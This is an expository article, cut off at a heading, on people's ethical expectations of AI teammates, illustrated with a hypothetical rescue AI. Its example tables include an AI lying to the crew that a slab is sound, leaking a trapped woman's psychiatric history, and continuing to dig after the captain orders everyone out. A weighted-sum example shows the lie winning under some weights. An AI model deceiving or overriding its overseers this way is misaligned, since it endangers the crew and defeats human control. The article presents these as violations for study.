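# Which ethical principles people expect AI teammates to follow

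## What an AI teammate is and what it means to expect ethical conduct from it

An AI teammate is an artificial agent that has its own role in a team, shares the team's goal and works interdependently with the team's human members. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies from 2015 to 2025, in fields including games, aviation, defence, emergency response and healthcare. Performance was the most common subject, followed by trust. When an agent's advice can get someone hurt, people also judge the agent by ethical principles, which are general standards for conduct such as avoiding harm or treating people fairly. An ethical violation is an action or recommendation that breaches one of these principles.

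In a hypothetical rescue at a collapsed apartment building, an AI teammate combines readings from microphones, heat cameras and small drones into a map of where people may still be alive. It recommends whom to search for first and estimates the risk to the crew on each route. The firefighters dig and report what they find, and the AI revises the map. Nearly every recommendation involves a moral choice, because searching one part of the building first leaves people elsewhere waiting, and the fastest route may pass under a slab that could fall. The firefighters have no time to check most of what the AI tells them.

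### Ethics for machines and ethics for the people behind them

Machine ethics is the study of how machines could follow ethical principles when making decisions. According to Wikipedia's *Machine ethics*, Mitchell Waldrop seems to have first used the term in a 1987 magazine article. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson turned the subject into a research programme in the 2000s. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) asked how to make a machine's behaviour toward its users, and perhaps toward other machines, ethically acceptable. They also described a program that had derived an ethical principle from examples of correct judgements. The program covered only one kind of case, in which a competent patient has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try once more to change the patient's mind.

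Anderson and Anderson contrasted machine ethics with an ethics for people who use machines. *Machine Ethics*, the book they later edited, describes this older subject as a branch of applied human ethics, in which the machine is a tool and the people around it are wholly responsible for preventing misuse. This works less well for a machine that runs for long stretches without anyone intervening, because nobody is there to make ethical judgments when it acts.

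One of their examples raises questions of both kinds. In a demonstration video, a reminder robot asks an elderly woman to show her empty pillbox and then lectures her on taking her medication, while a relative watches over the internet. Whether the relative may watch is a question about how people use the machine, but the robot's own conduct is at issue when it lectures a competent adult who has just answered its question. Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, make much the same distinction between an ethics *of* machines, which binds designers, users and institutions, and an ethics *for* machines, which the system itself must have. They place all the policy documents on AI ethics in the first group.

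At the collapsed building, the makers and the fire service must answer for how well they tested the sensors and what they do with recordings of people calling for help. Machine ethics is about what should count when the AI ranks one void ahead of another. Engineers could build either of two kinds of ethical agent, which the philosopher James Moor distinguished and Anderson and Anderson's book discusses. An AI with a fixed limit on crew risk would be an "implicit" ethical agent, because its designers did the moral thinking in advance. An "explicit" ethical agent would represent several principles and weigh them in each case. A firefighter who sees only the recommendation may be unable to tell which kind she is working with. Susan Leigh Anderson thinks the difference still matters, since only a machine that has used a principle can cite it to justify what it did.

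### Teammate, tool, adviser, supervisor

The usual definition of a team comes from research on people. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) take it from the psychologist Eduardo Salas, who defines a team as two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. When a team includes a machine, researchers tend to add a condition that the machine must meet. Nathan McNeese and his co-authors reviewed 76 experiments on such teams. The criteria for that review, which McNeese lists in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, require the agent to hold a unique role and have a significant degree of agency, meaning some capacity to act on its own initiative.

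Two examples from aviation show how a teammate differs from a tool. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, point out that a pilot readily trusts her life to an autopilot and sets its heading much as she would pick a floor in a lift, but would probably recoil if her commander replaced her wingman with an autonomous drone on a dangerous mission. Both machines are sophisticated, and her safety depends on both. The autopilot does one predictable thing that she can verify, whereas with the drone she has to give up control and count on its help in situations that nobody specified beforehand. Lyons and colleagues conclude that a human-machine team needs five things: a machine with agency, communication, a way for the machine to convey its intent, shared mental models (matching pictures of the task and of who does what), and interdependence.

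The heat camera at the rescue site is a tool. A program that the crew consults once, to calculate whether a beam will hold, is an adviser. The mapping AI also gives advice, but it is a teammate because it has a continuing job that depends on the crew's reports, and the crew's next move depends on that job. It is not a supervisor, because it cannot order anyone into the building. Greenberg and Marble quote design guidance that would keep it that way, under which people can always redirect or override the system and it never removes the human operator from command.

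These boundaries are less firm in practice than in the definitions. An experiment that calls its agent a teammate but shows participants only a single recommendation has tested an adviser. The same software can also change category depending on how people approach it. Greenberg and Marble describe a study by Walliser and colleagues in which participants worked with a human or an autonomous partner, approaching the partner either as a collaborator or as something to direct like a tool. Those in the teaming condition sent significantly more messages about the task, and as many to the machine as to the human. However, participants sent acknowledgements and messages about performance only to human partners.

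### Whether "teammate" is the wrong word

Some researchers would drop the word "teammate". In a book extract published as *Hitting the Books*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that human teammates "are very different from computers", and he fears that the promise of a perfect teammate will leave users deceived and disappointed. He prefers "tele-bots", a name for devices under human control. SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* also quotes his concern that the metaphor encourages designers to copy human abilities when they could exploit what computers do better. In the same article, the information scientist Lionel Robert warns that when human-like robots act as peers, people misuse them out of emotional attachment, expect them to bear responsibility, and hold false beliefs about what they are suitable for.

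Greenberg and Marble argue that what matters between human teammates is that each recognises the other as a person who can come to harm. In their view, a machine has nothing to lose, so only the human in the relationship is vulnerable. Lou and colleagues are more receptive to the idea of AI team members but accept part of this argument. They grant that an AI cannot be entirely responsible for a decision and that this makes it less clear who is.

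The word "teammate" can simply describe a function. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US National Academies, counts an AI as a team member if it has its own duties and works interdependently with the other members. The report also notes that the definition of a team does not require every member to be human. On this reading, calling the mapping AI a teammate describes how the work is divided and leaves open whether the AI is conscious. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a scoping review, uses "teaming" to mean the most interdependent kind of collaboration plus social bonding, which restores much of the word's personal meaning. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the debate over whether AI is a tool or a teammate "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick" instead.

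The functional reply seems good enough for a definition. It does less to answer Robert's worries about what users will believe, because users do not read definitions. The Walliser result suggests that the framing alone can change how people behave toward the same machine. So when an experimenter introduces an agent as "your teammate", the word is part of the experimental treatment, and it may well raise the moral standard participants apply.

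People can expect ethical conduct from an AI teammate without first deciding whether it is a person. Moor asked whether a machine would need real intentionality, consciousness and free will to make ethical decisions, or whether "as if" versions would be enough. A recommendation to abandon a child to save equipment is bad whatever the answer, but the answer would affect who is to blame for it.

### Three senses of "expect"

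A sentence such as "people expect the AI to put the crew's safety first" can mean that people predict it will, think it should, or would prefer a machine built that way. Everyday use of "expect" doesn't distinguish these three meanings, and a carelessly worded questionnaire won't either.

Suppose the AI has found two places with signs of life. One person is calling from a stairwell that the crew can reach in ten minutes. Four people are probably alive in the basement, but reaching them means two hours of digging under an unstable slab. The captain predicts that the AI will recommend the stairwell, because it has put the quickest rescue first in every drill. She thinks it ought to recommend the basement, because more lives are at stake there and her crew has accepted that kind of danger. If the manufacturer asked her what to build, she would choose a system that shows the odds for each place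 without ranking them, because she will have to answer for the decision and would rather make it herself.

Her attitudes are consistent. If the AI recommends the stairwell, she is not surprised, but she thinks the advice is wrong. If it recommends the basement, she is surprised and approves, though she may still wish it had not ranked the two. A researcher who measured only her surprise would therefore infer the opposite of her moral view.

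The term "ethical expectation" uses the second sense, a person's view of how an agent ought to act. The captain's expectation is evidence of her view, but she may be wrong. Anderson and Anderson write that ethics goes far beyond laypersons' intuitions and that engineers should defer to ethicists about which behaviour is acceptable. They think it unwise to build machines that act autonomously where ethicists disagree. That rule would be hard for a rescue AI to meet, because people can reasonably disagree about how much danger a crew should face to save one more life. The rule still leaves room for surveys of ordinary people, who can report what they would accept from a machine working beside them even if they cannot settle what is right.

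### How researchers find out, and what they measure

In a vignette study, participants judge short written or filmed scenarios. Lyons and colleagues describe one in which researchers wrote accounts of technologies with many or few teammate-like traits. Readers who saw a technology as more interdependent, communicative and focused on the team tended to feel more committed to it. The method's strength is control, because a researcher can give two groups the same collapsed-building scenario, change only whether the AI lied about the slab, and attribute any difference in judgement to the lie. Vignettes can also include deaths, which laboratory experiments cannot. However, they cannot show how people act under the physical conditions and time pressure of a real rescue, or how their judgements change after weeks of working with the agent.

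A simulated-agent study, also called a Wizard of Oz study, gets closer to measuring behaviour. Participants carry out a task with what they believe is an AI, while a hidden person or a script produces its words and actions. Researchers can make the agent breach a principle at a chosen moment and then watch whether participants keep taking its advice. However, the simulated agent has only the faults that the person or script gives it. Lyons and colleagues report on a drone task in which a working synthetic agent took one of three team roles. Teams with the agent did as well as all-human novice teams, but they tended to volunteer less information to one another, a weakness that a person playing the agent might easily have covered up.

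The other difficulty is creating high enough stakes. Ethics boards will not let researchers endanger volunteers, and Greenberg and Marble doubt that losing a little of an experimenter's money makes most people feel truly vulnerable. In their experiment, they used virtual reality to place participants at great heights and above pits of hazards, with a robot partner that could save or betray them.

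Interviews are better than experiments at revealing people's reasons, but weaker at establishing causes. Lyons and colleagues report that when researchers asked workers about the "intelligent" technologies they used, about a third regarded theirs as a teammate. Four coders then sorted the workers' explanations into themes, including humanness. An interview with firefighters could reveal a moral concern that no experimenter had thought to include in a scenario, but it could not establish how common that concern is or whether it would change what the firefighters do.

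Several measures recur in these studies. An ethicality rating is a participant's score for how ethical an agent or its action is. Performance trust is confidence that the agent can do its task reliably. Moral trust is confidence that it is honest, fair and concerned for others. The distinction between the two kinds of trust follows research on people, which, as Greenberg and Marble explain, bases trust on ability, benevolence and integrity. They argue that a machine can have benevolence and integrity only by inheriting them from its designers. If so, a participant who reports moral trust in the rescue AI may be reporting trust in the company that made it. The distinction is still useful in experiments on violations, because an agent can assess a building accurately and lie about what it found.

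Reliance is acting on an agent's advice or leaving a task to it, whether or not one claims to trust it. The captain might give the stairwell recommendation a low ethicality rating, doubt that the AI gives any weight to her crew's lives, and still follow the recommendation because the AI has the only map. Greenberg and Marble warn against inferring trust from behaviour because a heavy workload forces people to accept a machine's advice, and teams bring in such machines where workloads are heavy.

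## The ethical principles an AI teammate's advice can respect or breach

Researchers who study AI teammates take their ethical principles mainly from medicine, the ethics of war and guidelines for AI. In 1979, the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles of biomedical ethics: beneficence (help people), non-maleficence (do not harm them), autonomy (respect their own decisions) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). These principles suit a rescue well because people under rubble, like patients, are hurt and depend on strangers, and some cannot speak for themselves. When a patient refuses treatment, as in the cases that Anderson and Anderson's program handled, beneficence conflicts with autonomy.

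The ethics of war applies when people are already trying to kill each other, so its principles limit harm. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and aim only at combatants. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Necessity permits only as much force as a legitimate military purpose requires. *From Military to Healthcare* (Oniani, Hilsman and colleagues, 2023) explains why distinction is a particular problem for AI. Soldiers cannot always recognise a combatant by sight, and some people argue that identifying one from body language requires a human in the decision.

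The table applies these principles to the collapsed building. It also covers privacy, honesty and human control, which matter for AI teammates in any setting. For the principles of war, the scenario is that shelling brought the building down and soldiers are digging while a gunman fires from the block opposite.

| Principle | What it requires | A recommendation that breaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | Do not harm people | Free a man with the fast jack, which will break his hand, when the slow jack would free him unhurt |
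| Beneficence | Help people when you can | Stop at the planned hour, although a heat camera shows a faint signal and a rested crew wants to go on |
| Autonomy | Let competent people decide about their own lives | Sedate a man and carry him out safely after he has refused to leave without his wife |
| Justice, or fairness | Treat people alike unless they differ in a relevant way | Search the owners' flats before the tenants' flats, although the odds are the same in both |
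| Privacy | Share personal information only with consent or for a good reason | Read out a woman's psychiatric history on an open radio channel, although no rescuer needs it |
| Honesty | Do not deceive people | Tell a frightened man that his dog is safe, although nobody has found it |
| Human control | Leave people able to direct and overrule the system | Keep digging in a safe spot after the captain has ordered everyone out |
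| Distinction | Attack combatants only | Shoot at anyone who leaves the block opposite |
| Proportionality | Do not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain | Bomb the block to stop the one gunman, with forty residents inside |
| Necessity | Use only the force that a military purpose requires | Burn down a barracks that the enemy has abandoned for good |

These examples are contrived because most bad advice breaches several principles at once. If an AI lies about a slab and the slab kills a firefighter, a low ethicality rating could reflect the lie, the death or both. To test whether people object to lying itself, an experimenter needs a lie that hurts nobody, which is why the table's example of lying involves a missing dog. Fairness is especially hard to isolate, since whoever the crew searches for last also gets less help. The example with the flats works only if the crew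 can expect to save the same number of people in either order.

### What a recommendation can breach and what only people can

Guidelines for AI list more principles, partly because they cover the whole life of a system. *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* (2022) sets out nine themes: fairness and non-discrimination, privacy, safety and security, human control of technology, transparency and explainability, accountability, promotion of human values, professional responsibility, and sustainable development. A single piece of advice can breach the first two. It can also breach the part of "safety and security" that forbids harm to humans, but that theme also requires a system to resist outside threats, which is the responsibility of engineers.

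Some of the other themes also apply to both an AI's advice and its design. An AI undermines human control if it urges a firefighter to ignore the captain, but only its makers can give the captain a working override. Transparency means that people can understand and check what the system does. An AI can breach it by giving a misleading reason for a recommendation, but its designers decide whether it can give reasons at all. Transparency differs from honesty, because an AI could explain its reasoning in full and still advise the crew to lie to a trapped man. Promotion of human values covers human dignity and the common good, and is so broad that almost any bad advice would breach it.

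Accountability, professional responsibility and sustainable development mainly apply to people and organisations. Accountability requires continuous assessment of a system and liability when it fails to meet the rules. Professional responsibility means that designers should consult the people affected and think about long-term effects. Sustainable development concerns waste and the environment. The duty to consult firefighters before building a system, for example, falls on its designers, and the system can't fulfil it by giving good advice about where to dig.

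*Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* nevertheless calls for both the AI and its developers to be accountable. It is hard to see what this would mean for the AI. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) discusses the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit's conditions for holding an agent morally responsible. The agent must be able to make normative judgements about its options, have access to the relevant evidence, and have the control needed to choose between them. The mapping AI has plenty of evidence about the building, but whether it makes moral judgements is disputed, and the captain makes the final choice. The fire service can correct the AI or switch it off, but would still have to seek an explanation or compensation from people.

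The US Defense Department's list, published in 2020, focuses even more on the organisation. Its five principles are that AI should be responsible (people exercise judgement and answer for its use), equitable (they take steps to minimise unintended bias), traceable (they understand and can audit how it works), reliable (it has defined uses and is tested for them) and governable (they can detect unintended behaviour and shut the system down). Only equity translates easily into a standard for a single recommendation. An unreliable recommendation can be a mistake without being unethical. If an AI mishears a water pipe as a voice and sends the crew to an empty room, that should lower performance trust but need not affect moral trust.

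Oniani and colleagues also report NATO's list, which adds lawfulness, a principle that advice can breach. For healthcare, they propose keeping the Defense Department's themes and adding privacy, lawfulness, empathy and autonomy. Most of these additions concern how a system treats the person it is dealing with, which the Defense Department's five principles barely cover.

### The Agent-Deed-Consequence model

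The Agent-Deed-Consequence model is an attempt to explain how people judge an action overall when it is good in one respect and bad in another, which a list of principles does not show. According to *Deciphering moral intuition* (Dubljević, Sattler and Racine, 2018), people quickly and mostly unconsciously evaluate the character and intentions of whoever acted (Agent), what they did (Deed) and what came of it (Consequence), and then combine the three evaluations.

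Each component matches a major moral theory. Virtue ethics is about character, deontology is about duties and required or forbidden acts, and consequentialism is about the balance of benefit and harm. The same principle can matter in all three theories. If the AI leaks a woman's psychiatric history, a deontologist objects that it broke a duty of confidence, a consequentialist worries about what others will do with the information, and a virtue ethicist sees a lack of respect for her.

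When all three evaluations agree, the model predicts that the overall judgement will agree with them. For mixed cases, *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* offers a weighted sum:

M = (wA × A) + (wD × D) + (wC × C), where wA + wD + wC = 1

A, D and C are scores from 1 to 5 for the agent, the deed and the consequence. The weights determine how much each component counts, and M is the moral value of the option. The formula can compare options but can't generate them. In this version, the AI assigns the scores and a programmer or user sets the weights.

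The choice of weights can decide the outcome. An example, with invented numbers, is the earlier case of the man in the stairwell and the four people under the unstable slab in the basement. If the AI reports the danger honestly, the crew will probably stay out of the basement and save only the man. If it claims the slab is sound, the crew will probably go in and save all five.

| Option (invented scores) | A | D | C | M with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | M with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
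|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the danger | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Claim that the slab is sound | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

With the first set of weights, honesty scores 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 3.5 and wins. With the second set, the lie wins by the same margin. If agent and deed always have equal weight, the verdict changes when the weight on consequences passes 0.5. The formula doesn't determine which side of 0.5 is correct. A deontologist and a consequentialist could accept every score in the table and still disagree about the lie because they would choose different weights.

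### Whether people judge this way

Dubljević and colleagues ran the first direct test of the model in 2018, using stories about humans. They asked 525 people online to judge a man whose doctor suspects that he has syphilis. The man has been loyal to his wife or unfaithful, tells her the truth or lies, and turns out to be healthy or to have infected her. Each participant rated all eight versions on a ten-point scale of moral acceptability. All three components affected the ratings. Telling the truth added 4.4 points, loyalty 1.9 and the good outcome only 0.5.

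In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) tested the model on professional philosophers, whom they expected to hold clearer views about moral theory. They analysed answers from 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. Each read two stories about everyday driving. In one, a parent who is either caring or abusive is late for the school run. The parent either stops at a yellow light or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor crash. In the other, a son is driving his mother's cat to the vet.

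All three components again affected the ratings. Whether the driver obeyed the traffic rules explained about 10% of the variance, the driver's character 5% and the outcome 4%. However, the cat story fitted the model poorly. When the researchers analysed the school run alone, character explained 15%, rule-following 12% and the outcome 4%, so the order of the top two depends on whether the cat story is included.

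The philosophers' moral theories made no detectable difference to how they weighed the components. Those who leaned towards consequentialism, for example, did not give significantly more weight to outcomes. Pflanzer and colleagues suggest that people may share a core of moral intuitions about traffic whatever theory they hold. They may be right, but the survey could easily have missed a real difference, because it included only 37 deontologists and each person judged just two stories.

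A follow-up from September 2026 makes the weights look much less stable. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) gave slightly adapted versions of both stories to 457 professional ethicists. About half read the stories, and the rest watched them as animated clips. A good character raised ratings by 2.4 points out of ten, and a journey without a collision raised them by 1.1. Obeying the traffic rules had no significant overall effect because its effects in the two groups cancelled out. Ethicists who watched the clips rated law-abiding drivers 1.7 points higher than rule-breakers, but those who read the text rated them 1.4 points lower. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation, though readers may have thought of the violations as minor breaches of convention.

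The same researchers also showed clips on a 360-degree screen to 146 students. Character again had the strongest influence, at around three points, while rule-following and outcomes each counted for less than one. The researchers acknowledge that the stories may have exaggerated the importance of character, since an abusive parent is hard to overlook. Even so, if a designer copied the weights of the ethicists who read the text, the car would be rated as more moral for ignoring stop signs.

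All the drivers in these experiments were human. The results support the general idea that people attend to character, conduct and outcome, but they do not show how much weight people give each one when judging a machine. Even for humans, they do not establish weights that hold across different stories.

### Whether a good outcome can offset a forbidden act

A study of a human teammate gives reason to doubt the weighted sum's implication that a good enough outcome can make up for almost anything. Sattler, Dubljević and Racine (2023), in *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, asked 1,349 employees in Germany about a woman called Alexandra, who is preparing for group work at a struggling company. In different versions of the story, she is known to be dedicated or lazy, she studies the relevant documents or takes a small dose of the illegal drug speed, and her group's ideas turn out better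 or worse than those of the other groups. Each participant read one version.

When Alexandra had studied the documents, a good result made her conduct about 2.4 points more acceptable on a ten-point scale. When she had taken speed, the same result added a statistically insignificant 0.14 points, and a reputation for dedication added even less. A weighted sum cannot produce this pattern, because it gives a good outcome the same value whatever she did. Participants seem to have counted the outcome in Alexandra's favour only if she had done nothing forbidden.

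In the syphilis story, a lie did not completely block the effect of a good outcome, which still raised the man's rating by about half a point if he had been unfaithful and nearly one point if he had been loyal. The lie itself had a much larger effect, lowering his rating by about four points or more. A good outcome did not come close to offsetting the forbidden act in either study.

However, nobody's life depended on Alexandra's drug use. Dubljević and colleagues point out that people who think lying is wrong may reluctantly accept a lie to a serial killer who asks where his intended victim is. In their second experiment, with 786 people and a story about a hijacked plane, they found that the components varied in strength when the stakes were high. People might therefore judge a lie that saves four people in a basement more leniently than they judged Alexandra. But that lie would also endanger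 the crew without their knowledge, while the lie to the killer doesn't endanger anyone innocent.

The rescue example in *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* could have tested the formula on such a case. A robot finds a conscious person with a leg stuck under debris and an unconscious person with a head wound, while two more people lie deeper in the wreckage.

 

In one version, the robot amputates without the man's consent and takes both people out. In another, it gets his consent, then obeys his order to leave. In the last, it gets his consent but disobeys the order, searches further and saves all four people.

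All three versions get a Deed score of 4, so amputating a conscious man's leg without asking him does not lower the robot's score on that component. Because the Deed scores are identical, the weight given to the deed cannot affect the ranking. The version in which the robot saves four people ranks first under both of the paper's sets of weights, shown in the table above. The paper describes its scores as arbitrary illustrations, but they do not test how the formula would treat the man's lack of consent.

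The paper also gives a stricter version of the model, in which the overall judgement is negative if any component is negative. Under this rule, the amputation without consent would be judged negatively if the deed scored low enough. So would a firefighter's brave but failed attempt to save a child, although Dubljević and colleagues expect people to excuse a bad outcome when the person and the act were good. A rule that makes the judgement negative whenever the deed is negative fits the answers about Alexandra better than either the strict rule or the sum, which excuses too much. However, one story about drug use is weak evidence for a general rule.

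Participants' willingness to work with Alexandra also depended on more than whether they approved of her conduct. Even when she had taken speed, a good result raised their willingness by about 0.8 points among those who judged her conduct equally acceptable. Participants only said what they would be willing to do, but this suggests that a team might keep a useful colleague whose methods it condemns.

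### What character an AI could have

The Agent score is the hardest to assign to a machine. In the amputation example, the robot scores 5 for character when it obeys the man and tells him about the alternative, and 4 when it disobeys. But obeying and informing are actions, so they arguably belong under Deed.

People similarly judge an agent's character by its conduct. In two studies in *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences*, participants rated agents who had made bad choices as less kind and less trustworthy than agents who had made good ones. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that an immoral act by a human or an AI led people to attribute to that agent more negative moral agency, roughly a capacity to do wrong.

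If people infer character from the deed, the formula counts the deed twice. This affects the result in the case of the unstable slab, where honesty scored 3.5 and the lie 2.9 with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The whole difference came from rating the AI's character (the Agent score) lower for the lie. If the AI gets the same Agent score for both options, on the grounds that it is the same machine either way, the two options tie.

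One answer is that an AI has no character to score. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a computer can be an intentional system, something we can sensibly describe as having purposes. All moral agents are intentional systems, but some intentional systems, such as infants, are not moral agents. On this view, the rescue AI could aim to save lives without deserving praise. Any virtue would belong to its designers, as Greenberg and Marble argue about integrity.

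The model may need only a thinner notion of character. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car has functional counterparts of intention and character in its goals and its driving style, such as how hard it brakes or whether it gives way. *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* describes research in which people saw a security robot as more benevolent, and as having more integrity, when its description said it would sacrifice itself than when it said it would protect itself. The effect was strongest when people believed that the robot controlled its own actions rather than being operated remotely. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, likewise break blame down into judgements about what an agent knew, what it wanted and what its action caused. Without settling whether the mapping AI is conscious, a firefighter could ask whether it had the reading that showed the slab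 moving, and whether it was trying to protect the crew or only to find survivors quickly.

Character in this thinner sense is a stable tendency, and one recommendation is poor evidence of it. An AI's character is easier to test than a person's, because its makers can run it through a thousand simulated collapses and count how often it hides a danger from the crew. The count would apply only to the version they tested, since a software update could change the AI's character.

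## Which kinds of ethical violation people tell apart

Suppose that during one shift, the AI at the collapsed building tells the crew that a slab is sound although its own readings show the slab moving, and also reads out a trapped woman's psychiatric history on an open radio channel. The captain may think the lie was worse. Even if she finds the two acts equally bad, she may think they are wrong in different ways, since one deceived her crew and the other exposed a stranger. She may also respond to them differently. After the lie she might check every slab herself, and after the leak she might just take the AI off the radio.

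Each of these claims needs different evidence. Ratings of wrongness can show that people think one violation is worse than another, but not that they see a difference in kind, because people could rate one violation as worse just for having more of the same fault. To find a difference in kind, researchers have to ask people to sort violations or explain what is wrong with them. To find out whether people respond differently, researchers have to measure a response, such as trust, blame or a decision to switch the AI off.

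### Textor and colleagues' scenarios

*Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teaming* (Textor, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared types of ethical violation by an AI teammate. In the first of its two studies, participants responded to scenarios in which the AI recommended actions that either respected or violated a set of ethical principles. Violations affected both participants' trust in the AI and their ratings of how ethical it was, but the type of violation affected only the ethicality ratings.

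The abstract omits the number of participants, the list of principles, the wording of the scenarios, the rating scales and the scores for each principle. It supports the claim that people rate some violations as worse than others, but it does not identify the worst ones or give the size of the gap. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) remark in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey of the field, that violations, especially of proportionality, eroded trust. If they mean this experiment, their remark is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which reports no effect of violation type on trust.

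### Why a missing effect on trust doesn't mean equal damage

An experiment with too few participants can miss a real difference, so the trust result doesn't show that every type of violation damages trust equally. Suppose that a lie lowers trust by 0.3 points more than a privacy breach does on a seven-point scale, and that individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. If 50 people judge the lie and another 50 judge the breach, a standard test will detect the difference only about one time in six. To detect it four times in five, the researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group.

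It also doesn't follow that the type of violation matters more for ethicality than for trust. Two effects of almost the same size can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance, so researchers have to test the difference directly to show that the effects differ.

A Bayes factor helps to separate evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence, whereas a "not significant" result on a conventional test could mean either. It is the probability of the data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) reports Bayes factors for people's trust in human and robot advisers who recommended either action or inaction. For trust in an adviser's capacity, the factor for an overall difference between humans and robots was 0.160. The data were therefore about six times more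 likely if there was no difference, which is moderate evidence of no effect. For general trust, the factor for an interaction between the type of adviser and the type of advice was 0.667. The data were only 1.5 times more likely without an interaction, so the result was inconclusive.

In the same experiment, the type of advice clearly affected moral trust, which averaged 4.4 for advisers who recommended action and 3.8 for those who recommended inaction (Bayes factor 65). A single trust score can hide such an effect by combining moral trust with performance trust. For example, if a lie lowers moral trust by three points and performance trust by one, while a careless risk estimate does the reverse, the average falls by two points in both cases, although a captain would want to handle the two problems quite differently. A scale can also hide differences if every violation pushes most answers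 close to the bottom.

To show that all types of violation damage trust equally, researchers would have to decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then show that the true difference is very probably smaller. They would have to do this separately for moral trust and performance trust. The type of violation may still make little difference to trust, because people may take any serious violation as a sign that the agent will commit others.

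### Sorting violations by moral foundation

Most of the evidence on whether people distinguish kinds of ethical violation uses moral foundations theory, which tries to explain moral judgements across cultures with a few basic concerns. The usual six, with their violations in parentheses, are care (harm), fairness (unfairness), loyalty (betrayal), authority (subversion), purity or sanctity (degradation) and liberty (oppression). For example, an employee betrays his company by joking with competitors about its bad year, and a girl subverts her father's authority by taking the car after he has forbidden it.

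Both examples come from a standard set of scenarios about human wrongdoers, which Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. They wrote 132 scenarios and asked people which foundation each one violated. They kept the 90 for which at least 60% of people chose the intended foundation and no more than 20% chose any other single foundation.

Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, rewrote some of these scenarios to make the offender a machine. For example, a tenant who bribes a landlord became a phone assistant that bribes a contractor. They ran two online vignette studies, with 135 and 281 participants. Each participant read one scenario per foundation, rated how wrong the behaviour was from 1 to 5, and chose from a list either a reason it was wrong or the option that it was not morally wrong. Participants in the first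 study read only about machines, while those in the second read either the machine scenarios or closely matched versions with a human offender. After discarding or reclassifying scenarios that did not work as intended, the researchers had only two left for authority and two for liberty.

The table gives the results for machine offenders.

| Violation | One of the scenarios | Chose the intended foundation, first study | Chose the intended foundation, second study | Saw no moral wrong, first study |
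|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A dog-training robot jabs a dog to make it do tricks | 57.0% | 64.7% | 10.4% |
| Unfairness | A robot referee makes bad calls that help its favoured team | 66.7% | 71.4% | 5.9% |
| Betrayal | A robot mascot boos its own school's team | 35.6% | 44.1% | 23.0% |
| Subversion | A robot turns its back while its user questions its work | 18.9% | 20.7% | 43.3% |
| Degradation | A robot in a morgue charges its spare battery on a dead body | 38.5% | 42.6% | 20.7% |
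| Oppression | An aptitude program forces a girl to enrol as a pre-med student | 47.8% | 34.4% | 23.3% |

People recognised unfairness and harm by a machine fairly reliably, but they rarely called anything a machine did subversion. Part of the reason is that many saw nothing wrong in the subversion scenarios. Even among participants who did see a wrong, only about a third in each study called it subversion, compared with 71% for unfairness in the first study. Participants also rated subversion by machines the least wrong in both studies, at about 2.7 out of 5, and unfairness the most wrong, at about 3.9. So people seem to have found the subversion scenarios both milder and harder to classify.

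Maninger and Shank had expected a division like this. In their view, harm, unfairness and degradation are wrong because of the outcome, whoever causes it, while betrayal, subversion and oppression depend on a social bond or a place in a hierarchy, which people may doubt a machine has. The results only partly fit this explanation, because participants recognised degradation by machines about as poorly as betrayal.

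*The AI Double Standard*, by contrast, cannot show which violations people tell apart, because it combines the answers to its questions on all six foundations into overall scales of positive and negative moral agency. A chatbot that seems likely to betray its colleagues could therefore get the same score as one that seems likely to treat them unfairly.

### A robot that answers moral dilemmas

In 2020, Jaime Banks published two experiments with a talking robot. In one, about 400 adults, roughly representative of the United States, watched videos of a narrator questioning either the robot or a young woman, both called Ray. The narrator posed a dilemma for each of the six moral foundations and asked one non-moral question. Some participants heard Ray uphold every foundation, and others heard Ray violate every one. In the laboratory experiment, 92 people asked Ray the same questions face to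 face, while a hidden operator controlled the robot.

Banks also asked participants which foundation each answer concerned. Online participants identified care and authority correctly most often, at 80% each, followed by fairness at 74%, purity at 71%, and loyalty and liberty at 64% each. In the laboratory, the rate was lower for loyalty, at 54%, and higher for care, at 93%.

Authority therefore scored far higher than in Maninger and Shank's studies. However, Banks's criterion accepted people who said that no foundation applied as well as those who chose the intended one. The figures also combine the robot's answers with the human's, and good answers with bad, so they could be high even if few people thought the robot was defying authority. Ray also gave a reason with each answer, which may have made the foundation easier to identify than in a one-sentence story about a robot turning its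 back.

Banks measured trust only once, after the robot Ray had given all seven answers, so the study cannot show how much trust Ray would have lost by betraying someone and doing nothing else wrong. For most of the foundations, people who thought worse of Ray's answer generally trusted Ray less.

### Whether the differences are differences in kind

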